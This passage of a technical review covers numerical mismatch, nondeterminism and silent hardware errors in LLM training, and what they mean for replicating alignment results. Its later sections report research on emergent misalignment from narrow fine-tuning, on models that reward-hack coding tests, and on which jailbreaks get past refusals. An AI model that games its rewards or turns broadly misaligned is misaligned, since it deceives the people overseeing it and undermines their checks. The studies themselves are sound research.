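One of the four zebra runs with unbiased rounding stayed stable for 130 steps and then fell to 34%. On Nim, the remedy was 10–30 points ahead through step 100, and then the two methods converged. On list functions, the lag helped. Without it, the model stopped writing out its reasoning by step 29 and gave only answers. When Gao and Gao restored a lag by sampling from a moving average of the weights, accuracy rose to about 71%. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and many settings were run only once, so the average gain may not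 carry over to larger models.

NVIDIA's experiments in *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* support the mechanism. Even when the sampler and the trainer computed bit-identical probabilities, bf16 needed more iterations than fp16 to reach the same reward. Learning sped up with each extra mantissa bit in simulated formats, up to the three tested, and stochastic rounding closed the gap with fp16. Doubling the bf16 learning rate also matched fp16's speed, but it moved the model about 1.5 times as far from its starting point at the same reward. On competition problems, plain bf16 usually caught up later in training, which suggests that on many tasks it slows learning more than it reduces final quality.

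### What each remedy restores

The main remedies correct different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance weights | The trainer's average update for the next token, where the cap does not apply | Bias on capped tokens, and the sampler's choice of earlier text |
| Score centering | A zero average update when the reward is constant | A covariance measured on the sampler's distribution |
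| fp16 | Closer probabilities and finer weight changes | Small differences, and a risk of overflow |
| Routing replay | The same experts in both engines | Rounding differences elsewhere |
| Identical arithmetic | Equal probabilities at equal weights | Old or rounded weights in the sampler |

Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues introduced for this problem, multiplies each token's gradient by $\min(p/q,\,C)$, with a cap $C$ such as 2. It caps the weights because the exact weights, $p/q$, can be extremely noisy. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on a trained mixture-of-experts model in which the theoretical limit on the gradient's error was more than 20 times higher with exact weights than with no weights.

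A fixed cap mostly affects tokens about which the model is unsure. Yu and colleagues show that

$$\frac pq=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the engines in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$). For the same gap, $e^\varepsilon=3$, a token with $p=0.1$ has a weight of 2.8, which the cap cuts to 2, while a token with $p=0.99$ has a weight of 1.02. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on $p$. They therefore replace the fixed cap with $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which treats equal gaps equally. This gave the best average score on all three of the models they tested.

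Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift with score centering, which replaces the score $s$ with $s-\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ so that it averages to zero under $q$. The sampler only has to record the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens, and the code estimates the rest from the trainer. They compared methods on the 30-billion-parameter model using samplers with progressively coarser number formats. With moderate compression, score centering reached 52% training accuracy and truncated weights reached 51%, while the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps. With severe compression, score centering reached 30% and truncated weights 12%, while every other method ended below 5%. They deliberately exaggerated the mismatch so that differences would appear in short runs. Extending the result to ordinary mismatch assumes that the drift builds up in the same way over a longer run.

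The right correction depends on what causes the mismatch. Li and colleagues split the mismatch exactly into a numerical part, which remains when both engines use the sampler's weights, and a lag, which arises because the trainer's weights have been updated since they were last copied to the sampler. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown for 40 steps, with either an 8-bit sampler or one that kept its initial weights. Ordinary training with a matching sampler reached 46.5% accuracy.

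| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The numerical part stayed about the same size throughout, so removing its average effect was enough. The lag grew with every update because the bias it left carried into the next update and increased the lag further. Score centering alone does not stop this feedback. The test had only 64 problems, so the small differences among the three corrections in the 8-bit column mean little, but the differences in the other column are large.

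These two corrections also differ in which engine they treat as the target. Importance weights estimate the gradient of the reward that the trainer's distribution would earn. Users, however, receive text from an inference engine. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, point out that weights that are best for the trainer need not be best for the sampler. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, go further and argue that the sampler is the policy that training should improve. Their method inserts the sampler's recorded internal values into the trainer's forward pass and then computes gradients through the trainer. They prove that score centering is the special case that inserts only the logits, the final scores before the model converts them to probabilities. In both cases the gradient with respect to the logits is

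$$-A\,(e_y-q),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. The trainer's probabilities $p$ have dropped out. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the full method with an added weighting rule solved 55.9% of validation problems, against 45.6% for score centering. On the 30-billion-parameter model the two reached the same final score. Adding truncated weights to score centering slowed learning in their larger experiments, but helped on a small one. A developer who states the objective as "expected reward" has therefore left open which engine's distribution the expectation covers, and the remedies give different answers.

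Changing the number format addresses the mismatch closer to its source. Qi and colleagues attribute the instability to bf16's coarse rounding, and report that fp16 made training more stable across several algorithms and models. Their explanation is probably incomplete, because NVIDIA found that models learned faster in fp16 even when the sampler and trainer matched exactly. Part of fp16's benefit must therefore come from preserving more weight updates. But in NVIDIA's early tests with a 397-billion-parameter model on software tasks, fp16 training overflowed frequently, and each overflow wasted the responses collected for that step.

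In mixture-of-experts models, routing replay records which experts the sampler used for each token and has the trainer use the same ones, while gradients still flow to the router. Ma, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). They call routing differences the main source of instability in these models. Yu and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Rounding explained the many small gaps between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities, but routing differences greatly increased the number of very large gaps.

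Using identical arithmetic in the sampler and trainer eliminates the numerical mismatch, but this has been hard to do at full speed. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) made a sampler that split each layer across four GPUs match a trainer that did not split layers. They had to replace the linear layers, fix the block size in attention, turn off a speed optimization for long prompts, and share the code for normalization and other small operations. Zhu and colleagues estimate that making the sampler and trainer add numbers in the same order can reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

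Two systems from November 2026 reduce that cost. *Detent (2026)* makes the choice of GPU routine independent of the batch, which lets the sampler run at nearly its normal speed. Zhu and colleagues' UNIMATCH doesn't require an agreed order of addition. Where possible, it divides the work so that each GPU computes complete outputs, leaving no partial sums to add across GPUs. Elsewhere it converts partial sums to integers before adding them, because integer addition gives the same result in any order. UNIMATCH's steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as those of the unmodified engines.

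Evidence is mixed on whether corrections that take less compute can replace identical arithmetic. In Zhong and colleagues' GRPO runs, truncated weights came close to the matched run when the code also discarded responses with a large total mismatch, but in Zhu and colleagues' larger run, truncated weights alone did not prevent the collapse. Zhong and colleagues note that without a matched run to compare against, developers must choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

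### The case for blaming the learning rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch is not a fixed numerical fault, because the optimizer moves the weights into regions where numerical differences have larger effects. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and its accuracy collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch rose. The length of the gradient had also been growing, which they interpret as noise overtaking the signal. When they cut the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, the mismatch stayed small and training remained stable.

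To reduce the mismatch, they lower the learning rate during training. In both models they trained, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more at around step 100. They use this jump as a warning and then halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. This schedule kept the mismatch low and raised peak validation accuracy. They also prove that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times $T^2$, where $T$ is the response length, so tripling the length raises this bound ninefold, although the actual error could grow more slowly.

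The matched-engine experiments contradict the strong form of this diagnosis, that the optimizer alone causes the collapse. Zhong et al. and Zhu et al. used the same recipe for their matched and unmatched runs, so under that diagnosis the matched runs should have collapsed too, but they kept improving. NVIDIA prevented a collapse by changing a compiler setting in the sampler, which has no direct effect on the optimizer.

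The evidence fits a weaker claim well, that a lower learning rate slows the accumulation of drift, because the drift enters each update multiplied by the learning rate. In Li and colleagues' experiments with old sampler weights, runs at half the learning rate followed the same course as the original runs but took twice as many steps. By that rule, a run at a tenth of the rate would need about 3,000 steps to reach the point where Zhang and colleagues' original run failed at 300. If it stays stable for fewer steps than that, the collapse may only have been delayed. However, Zhang and colleagues report that their slow run did not simply follow the fast run's course over more steps, because it improved suddenly at around 1,500 steps. Running their schedule on matched engines would show how much of its benefit comes from limiting the mismatch and how much from better optimization in general.

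Zhang and colleagues are also right that the mismatch can grow during training. Zhu and colleagues saw its one-sided part grow from under a tenth of the average gap to about half. Li and colleagues found that the numerical part stayed constant, but they tracked it for only 40 steps and stopped well before any collapse.

Lowering the learning rate can also make the mismatch look smaller than it is. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in Gao and Gao's study, a rate of 0.000001 changes 0.3–0.7% of the served weights per step by their calculation, and a rate of 0.0000003 changes only 0.13%. At the lower rate, the trainer and the sampler agree closely because both use weights that hardly change, while the master copy moves further ahead of those weights.

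## Why identical runs differ and whether that changes the objective

Running the same training program twice with the same random seed, data and settings often produces two different models. The seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, the result of a long sum depends on that order.

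### What changes the order of a sum

| Source | Effect on the sum | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Cores add their parts in the order they finish | On every run |
| Automatic kernel selection | The library times several routines and keeps the fastest, and each groups the sum differently | When a job starts |
| Batch-dependent tiling | A small batch leaves cores idle, so the library splits each sum among more of them | When the batch size changes |
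| Communication order | Ranks add their gradients along a different ring or tree | When network conditions change |
| Number of ranks | There are more or fewer partial sums | When the layout changes |
| GPU model | Different core counts and instructions lead to different groupings | When the hardware changes |

An atomic addition lets many GPU cores add to one number without losing any contribution, but the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the forward pass usually contains no atomic additions, although the backward pass of flash attention often has them. Atomic additions therefore don't explain all the variation in language models, though people often blame them for it.

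Tiling matters more in the forward pass. A kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) usually multiplies matrices by giving each core one tile of the output. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The library may therefore split each sum among several cores, which changes how the numbers are grouped when they are added.

When values are summed across machines, the communication library sets the order of addition, which may change when a network card fails or bandwidth drops. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one training configuration on five network layouts, and the losses differed by up to about 0.01 within 100 steps.

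Moving the job from 64 GPUs to 128 changed the loss by around 1 in their plot, a hundred times more. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Zheng and colleagues note that the framework picks different parallel strategies at different scales. A new number of ranks can also change token weights or the scope of a balancing loss. A developer who sees such a gap can't assume it is harmless.

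Changing the GPU model can change a run's results even on a single machine. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) notes that NVIDIA's matrix library repeats its results only with the same software version, GPU architecture and number of cores.

### Kernels that repeat and kernels that ignore the batch size

A kernel can give the same result every time it runs on the same input and still give a different result for one example when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got the same bits each time. But when they multiplied only the first row of the first matrix by the second, the result differed from the first row of the full product.

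This explains why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely token. The sampler processes each request alongside other users' requests, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, another sampler.

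A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each example in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one tile size and one instruction for all shapes. Attention is harder, because a long text needs several cores even when there is only one request. Thinking Machines split the text by fixing the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces, so a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

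In pretraining, the batch usually has the same shape at every step, so deterministic kernels are enough to reproduce a run on the same machines. If an engineer halves the micro-batch to fit a smaller GPU, batch-invariant kernels keep each example's forward pass the same, but not the weight gradients, because each gradient is a sum over the tokens in the batch and the code now groups those tokens differently. In reinforcement learning, the sampler's load can change the training text, in addition to the mismatch between engines that the previous section described.

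### What determinism costs

Deterministic training can now run at almost full speed. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues measured step times within 0.01% of ordinary training's. They turned on every deterministic option in the software, fixed the communication order, and rewrote kernels whose results depended on timing, such as those that send tokens to experts. The figure doesn't include that engineering work, and a team that only turns on the options may see a larger slowdown. For example, a common version of flash attention repeats some calculations to avoid atomic additions in the backward pass, adding 40% to the arithmetic.

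Batch invariance has caused larger slowdowns. Thinking Machines' matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's. Their whole sampler took 42 seconds on a test that ordinary vLLM finished in 26, though they had done little to optimize it. Detent, described earlier, has since brought a batch-invariant sampler close to normal speed.

### How a last-bit difference grows

Suppose two runs use the same batches, but their weights differ by a tiny amount $\delta$. Under plain SGD, one step changes the difference to approximately

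$$\delta\leftarrow(I-\eta H)\,\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the difference by $1-\eta h$. In a gentle valley, where $h$ is positive and $\eta h$ is below 2, the difference shrinks. It grows where the loss curves downward, and also where a valley is so steep that $\eta h$ exceeds 2. If a direction has $\eta h=-0.01$, the difference grows by 1% per step and takes about 1,160 steps to go from 0.0000001 to 0.01.

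Some operations, such as the mixture-of-experts routing described earlier, immediately enlarge a small difference between runs. Adam's first step does too, because it depends almost entirely on each gradient's sign when the gradient's magnitude is well above $\varepsilon$. If rounding flips that sign, the corresponding weight differs between the two runs by about twice the learning rate.

Zhou and colleagues recorded such growth in a run on about a thousand GPUs, in which a faulty kernel changed a few numbers on one GPU. At step 3,080, the loss matched that of a correct run. At step 3,081 it differed by 0.00001, and within 400 steps the gap had reached about 0.001. The fault may have recurred during those steps, so the first error may not account for all of the growth.

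In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence. They trained a model similar to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines whose chips sometimes miscalculate. Everything else was deterministic, so any difference came from the chips. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. On one machine, the weights matched those from the healthy machine exactly for 450 steps and then separated quickly.

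Most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly starts the separation, and that the shape of the loss then determines how fast the separation grows.

### How much the finished models differ

Researchers first measured this variation on models much smaller than today's. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham et al., 2020) found differences of up to 2.9 accuracy points between identical runs. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) found that changing a single bit in the starting weights caused about as much variation as using a new random seed. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang et al., 2021) found that variation from software and hardware barely affected overall accuracy but had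 a much larger effect on some subgroups of the data.

Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments show a similar pattern in a language model. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on multiple-choice questions and counted how many answers differed from those of a model trained on the healthy machine. The table shows three of the comparisons on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems:

| Change from the healthy run | Accuracy | Answers that changed |
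|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 0% |
| New data order, healthy machine | 38.8% | 57% |
| Node 5, with very rare errors | 37.2% | 35% |
| Node 11, with frequent errors | 36.8% | 39% |

In separate tests, Node 5 computed roughly one value in a trillion incorrectly, while Node 11 computed about 3% incorrectly in its worst type of module. Yet the two nodes changed a similar share of answers, which supports the view that the size of the first error matters little. MathQA probably exaggerates the instability, because a model with 37% accuracy has low confidence in most of its answers. On CosmosQA, where accuracy was about 91%, a new data order changed only 6.7% of the answers.

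These experiments used hardware errors, which are more severe than ordinary rounding differences. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues pretrained the same language model several times with one seed and compared the finished versions. How much rounding differences affect a large model therefore remains uncertain.

### Random variation and one-sided errors

Whether such differences change the objective depends on their average. Write the gradient that the code computes on a batch as

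$$u=g_B+b(\theta)+\xi,$$

where $g_B$ is the exact gradient on that batch, $b$ is the average error at the current weights, and $\xi$ is the part of the error that averages to zero. If $b=0$, the objective stays the same and only the path of training differs, as explained earlier. If $b$ isn't zero, the average update has changed, and no amount of repetition will cancel the error.

A small bias can eventually outweigh much larger noise. If $\xi$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent from step to step, its total effect after $T$ steps of plain SGD is about $\eta\sigma\sqrt T$. A constant bias $b$ adds up to $\eta bT$, which exceeds the noise after $(\sigma/b)^2$ steps. A bias one hundredth the size of the noise overtakes it after 10,000 steps, and many language-model runs last more than 100,000. This estimate ignores the growth of small differences and assumes the bias stays in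 the same direction.

Adding numbers in a random order doesn't guarantee that the bias $b$ is zero. In the earlier bf16 example of 256, 1 and 1, two of the three possible groupings give 256 and one gives 258. If each grouping is equally likely, the average is 256.67, below the correct total of 258. Identical runs share this bias, so comparing them shows only how much they vary around the wrong average. Finding the bias requires a more precise calculation.

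Nor does an exact repeat show that a run is correct:

| | Errors average to about zero | Errors lean one way |
|---|---|---|
| The run repeats exactly | Most sums in a fixed order | The wrong token divisor, or the biased rounding in flash attention |
| The run varies | Most atomic additions and network changes | A timing fault that sometimes loses part of a gradient |

Noise also shrinks Adam's average step, as it does in 4-bit training, but the effect of last-bit differences is negligible. Even independent noise with 1% of the gradient's typical size would increase $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by only about 0.005%.

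### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong value without reporting an error. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, attribute it to manufacturing defects that escape testing and to ageing chips. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

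These errors resemble both random variation and coding faults. Like random variation, they come and go. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same checkpoint on a cluster with a faulty GPU. The loss jumped suddenly in six of them, at different steps.

Like coding faults, though, the errors recur on the same device and depend on the data. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested miscalculated only for certain ranges of input values. Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty multiplication about 920,000 times. The correct result for that input was a huge negative number, and the wrong results (a value near zero, a large positive number and infinity) were all higher.

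A faulty chip can change the average update, but usually only slightly. To measure the error in a single step, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every update. On the worst machine, the gradient was off by at most 5.1% of its length. In a large run, averaging over many data-parallel ranks reduces the error further, unless the wrong value is enormous or infinite.

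The similar drift rates suggest that the chips mostly sent training along a different path toward the same objective. This evidence is incomplete because the distance between two sets of weights grows whether or not the errors are biased in one direction. To tell whether they are, researchers would need to train with several seeds on each machine and check whether the average result differs between machines.

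The damage can still be severe. On one machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model answered no questions correctly. Two other machines had similar jumps, but training continued long enough for the models to recover. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic hardware tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, so such tests offer weak protection.

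### How OpGuard finds the first wrong number

When two loss curves separate, an engineer needs to know whether the cause is an error or ordinary rounding. OpGuard, a debugging tool used at ByteDance, first removes the ordinary differences by giving both runs the same random seeds, data order, kernel choices and communication order. If the comparison starts from a checkpoint, it also restores the optimizer's state and the position in the data. Two correct runs should then match bit for bit.

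The tool records a 32-bit fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each operation, such as a normalization layer or an attention block. It then compares the two runs' records and reports the first operation whose fingerprints differ. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but swapping two rows doesn't, and two identical errors can cancel out.

In the thousand-GPU run described above, engineers had spent five days looking for the cause of a strange gradient norm. With OpGuard they found it in about 15 minutes. Two operations in the backward pass for word embeddings could interfere with each other, depending on their timing. The faulty kernel had been part of PyTorch for seven years.

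Zhou and colleagues applied the tool to 20 production failures, and in each it identified either the faulty operation or the first one that used its output. They then removed the controls on ordinary variation and allowed small numerical differences instead. The tool found the exact location in only 10 cases with a tolerance of 0.00001, and in 7 with a tolerance of 0.001. TTrace, which also relies on tolerances, flagged 11 of the 20. This is good evidence that removing harmless variation works better than setting a threshold above it.

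In its usual mode, OpGuard slows training by 25–45%. A lighter mode checks only the data that machines exchange and slows it by about 1%. OpGuard has identified 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which had passed their manufacturers' tests.

A mismatch found by OpGuard doesn't always mean the objective has changed. The tool treats a custom kernel as faulty if its output depends on timing, even if the kernel only adds the right numbers in a varying order. One of the 20 failures came from a different network layout, which Zhou and colleagues' own rules class as harmless, and another from two versions of AdamW that round differently. Other mismatches do affect the objective, as when two frameworks used different loss masks and so trained on different tokens.

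Like the comparison tests described earlier, the tool can't detect an error that both runs share, such as a wrong token divisor. When the runs use different numbers of tensor-parallel ranks, OpGuard avoids rounding differences by replacing the split layers with a simulation in which every rank does the full calculation. The test therefore bypasses the code that splits the layers and adds up the parts, where the faults in BLOOM and DeepSeek-V4-Flash could arise.

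## What this means for repeating alignment experiments

Alignment researchers often train a model and then measure one behaviour, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. If a second team follows the same recipe and gets a different result, the original finding may be wrong, or the difference may be due to chance, since results vary even between runs with the same setup. The two teams may also have unknowingly trained on different objectives, because their software divided the batch differently or masked different tokens.

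### How to interpret a failed replication

A difference in objective is usually the easiest of these explanations to test. The teams can load the same weights, compute the gradient on the same batch with both programs, and compare the results, as Plumbline does for training frameworks. If the gradients differ by more than rounding error, the second team tested a different objective, and its result is weak evidence against the original claim. If they match, the teams still have to compare the later steps, including clipping, the learning rate and the format of the stored weights.

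Chance is harder to rule out as the reason two studies disagree. Suppose repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points on some measure of refusal, and each study estimates an effect by subtracting the score of one control run from that of one treated run. Chance alone would then put the two estimates within about 12 points of each other 95% of the time. A replication that finds an effect of 3 points therefore does not contradict an original study that found 12.

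A failed replication counts against a finding when the two programs compute the same updates and the gap between their results is larger than random variation would explain. If the updates differ, the second team can retrain with the original program's weighting. If the effect then returns, the finding is real but narrower than it seemed, because it depends on a setting that the original paper may not have mentioned.

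### How averaging changes the weight of a refusal

As a hypothetical example, suppose half the examples in a safety data set are refusals of 20 tokens each, and the other half are helpful answers of 480 tokens each. Under a global token mean, the refusals get 20/500, or 4%, of the loss weight. If each example is its own micro-batch and the code averages the local means, the refusals get 50%, and each refusal token counts 24 times as much as an answer token.

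With local averaging and randomly filled micro-batches, the share depends on the micro-batch size:

| Sequences per micro-batch | Refusals' share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 5.5% |
| Global token mean, any size | 4% |

Halving the micro-batch from 2 to 1 to fit a smaller GPU nearly doubles the weight on refusals. The relative change is larger when refusals are rarer. If a tenth of the examples are refusals, they get 0.5% of the weight under the global mean and 10% with one example per micro-batch.

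Giving refusals more weight probably makes a model learn to refuse sooner. The effect on the finished model could be smaller, because refusals are often formulaic, and tokens the model already predicts well have small gradients whatever their weight.

Response length can mislead alignment researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that learned to misbehave from narrow training data and then seemed to recover after only a few well-behaved examples. Differences in response length explained much of this fast recovery. When lengths were evened out and the meaning preserved, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Length could have this effect through token weights, but a model can also learn to write shorter answers, so the result does not isolate the effect of the divisor.

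### Preference losses, KL penalties and loss masks

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of safety training, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y^+)-\Delta(y^-)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\sum_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. Some code divides $\Delta(y)$ by the number of tokens in $y$. If all responses have the same length, this only rescales $\beta$. Otherwise no choice of $\beta$ makes the two versions equal.

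Suppose the preferred response is a 20-token refusal and the rejected one is a 480-token harmful answer. Suppose also that training has raised the log-probability of each refusal token by 0.1 and lowered that of each answer token by 0.01. With sums, the difference in brackets is $2+4.8=6.8$, and 71% of it comes from the harmful answer. With means, it is $0.1+0.01=0.11$, and 91% comes from the refusal. Switching from sums to means therefore changes the main thing rewarded from making the harmful answer less likely to making the refusal more likely.

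A KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference model during reinforcement learning, raises the same issue. If the two models differ by 0.01 per token, the summed penalty is 0.2 for the refusal and 4.8 for the long answer. At a coefficient of 0.1, the refusal loses 0.02 of its reward and the long answer loses 0.48. If a good answer earns 1, that is a strong incentive to be brief. If the penalty is averaged over tokens instead, both lose 0.001. Readers can't tell which version was used if a paper reports only "a KL coefficient of 0.1".

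The effect of a loss mask mistake depends on the divisor. If the mask wrongly includes a 100-token prompt before each response in the refusal example, the refusal tokens' share falls from 4% to 2.9% under the global mean. With one example per micro-batch, it falls from 50% to 8.3%, because the prompt takes up most of the short example.

The timing of updates can matter even when the gradients are weighted correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF* (Shigida and Yu, 2025) compares two ways of training on good and bad solutions to school mathematics problems. One accumulates both gradients into a single step, and the other alternates between a step toward good solutions and a step away from bad ones. The paper derives that alternating adds a small term favouring model weights where the two gradients point the same way. In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama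 model, the accumulated run diverged and the alternating run did not. However, the alternating run used half the accumulated run's learning rate, while the paper's method called for about 0.71 times that rate, and the lower rate alone could explain its stability.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds and models

Some models misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, and Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried to repeat it. They reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each on insecure code and separately on secure code with two random seeds. The table gives the difference in misalignment between the insecure and secure versions on a 10-point scale, for the five models with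 a statistically significant difference on at least one seed:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently. That is true by their definition, but the results from the two seeds differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The gap between seeds is 0.95 points for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which they call inconsistent, and 1.36 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which they call consistent. A team that trained Llama-3.1-70B once could have reported either a successful or a failed replication, depending on the seed.

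Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models. One seed or the other would do this by chance about one time in 16, so the result only hints that the seeds had a shared influence across models, perhaps through the order of the examples.

The amount of training matters more than the seed in some of these models. After 8 of about 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task on both seeds but showed no detectable emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance while the difference in misalignment fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. Any fault that shrinks the updates could therefore produce a model that learns the task but shows no emergent misalignment. For example, a team that fine-tunes full weights in bf16 without a master copy might lose most of its small updates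 and conclude that the original finding was wrong. Researchers have not tested this directly.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is robust. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on a data set of reckless medical advice became misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow data set and found no strong examples of runs that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned. This does not necessarily contradict the success of early stopping, because the studies measured learning differently. Zhang and colleagues compared runs at similar or lower loss, but a model can write insecure code reliably while its training loss is still falling.

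Researchers have also studied the effect in model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Tice and colleagues in which models from all four pretraining data mixes became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The basic effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although its size in a given model is much less certain.

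### How much of this papers record

Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 LoRA adapters for one epoch on 5,400 examples, with a batch size of 128 and a loss on the model's own tokens only. Their methods section does not state how the code divided each batch or which divisor it used for the loss. Splitting each batch into 16 micro-batches of eight or 128 micro-batches of one would fit the description, but local averaging would give short and long examples different relative weights in the two cases.

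With a batch size of 128, 5,400 examples make 42 full batches and a last one of 24, which matches the reported 43 steps. The step count doesn't determine how the loss was averaged in that last batch. If the code averages over only the 24 examples, each has about five times the usual weight in its step, though a falling learning rate would reduce the effect.

Released code fills some of these gaps. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* studies whether models that learn to cheat on coding tests become misaligned more broadly, and its code and environments are open. It uses the DAPO loss and logs the KL divergence and importance sampling ratios. Those ratios can help a second team see whether the mismatch between its sampler and trainer is larger than in the original experiment.

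### Refusals in models trained from the same seed

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closest to measuring how hardware affects a safety result. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. Chang, Kuo and colleagues took 1-billion-parameter models from a public collection that has three pretraining runs for each of 25 data sets. They gave each model the same safety training and recorded 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

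They also repeated one of the pretraining runs twice on their own machines, with the original seed, data order and starting weights. They then measured whether pairs of models broke on the same prompts, with a correction for sampling noise:

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different safety-training seeds | 0.985 |
| The pretraining seed, with the run repeated | 0.844 |
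| Only the pretraining data | 0.814 |

Repeating a run with the same seed changed the model's weaknesses nearly as much as using a new seed. The weaknesses of the two repeats, which used the same hardware and software, correlated at only 0.851. Small differences in the order of GPU arithmetic were therefore enough to change which jailbreaks worked. Moving to different hardware and software lowered the correlation by a further 0.011, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

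Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model also worked best on a model from another pretraining run on the same data in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the safety-training seed changed. All these runs had the same stated objective, and there is no sign that their effective objectives differed. A second team therefore learns little about whether the objectives matched from finding that its model resists the original team's best jailbreak. These results partly answer how much rounding differences affect finished language models, at least at this size.

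Average rates vary too. Using one model's average non-refusal rate to estimate the rate for its data set gave a standard error of 3.44 points. When Chang and colleagues ranked two data sets using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the one based on all the models in 23.4% of comparisons.

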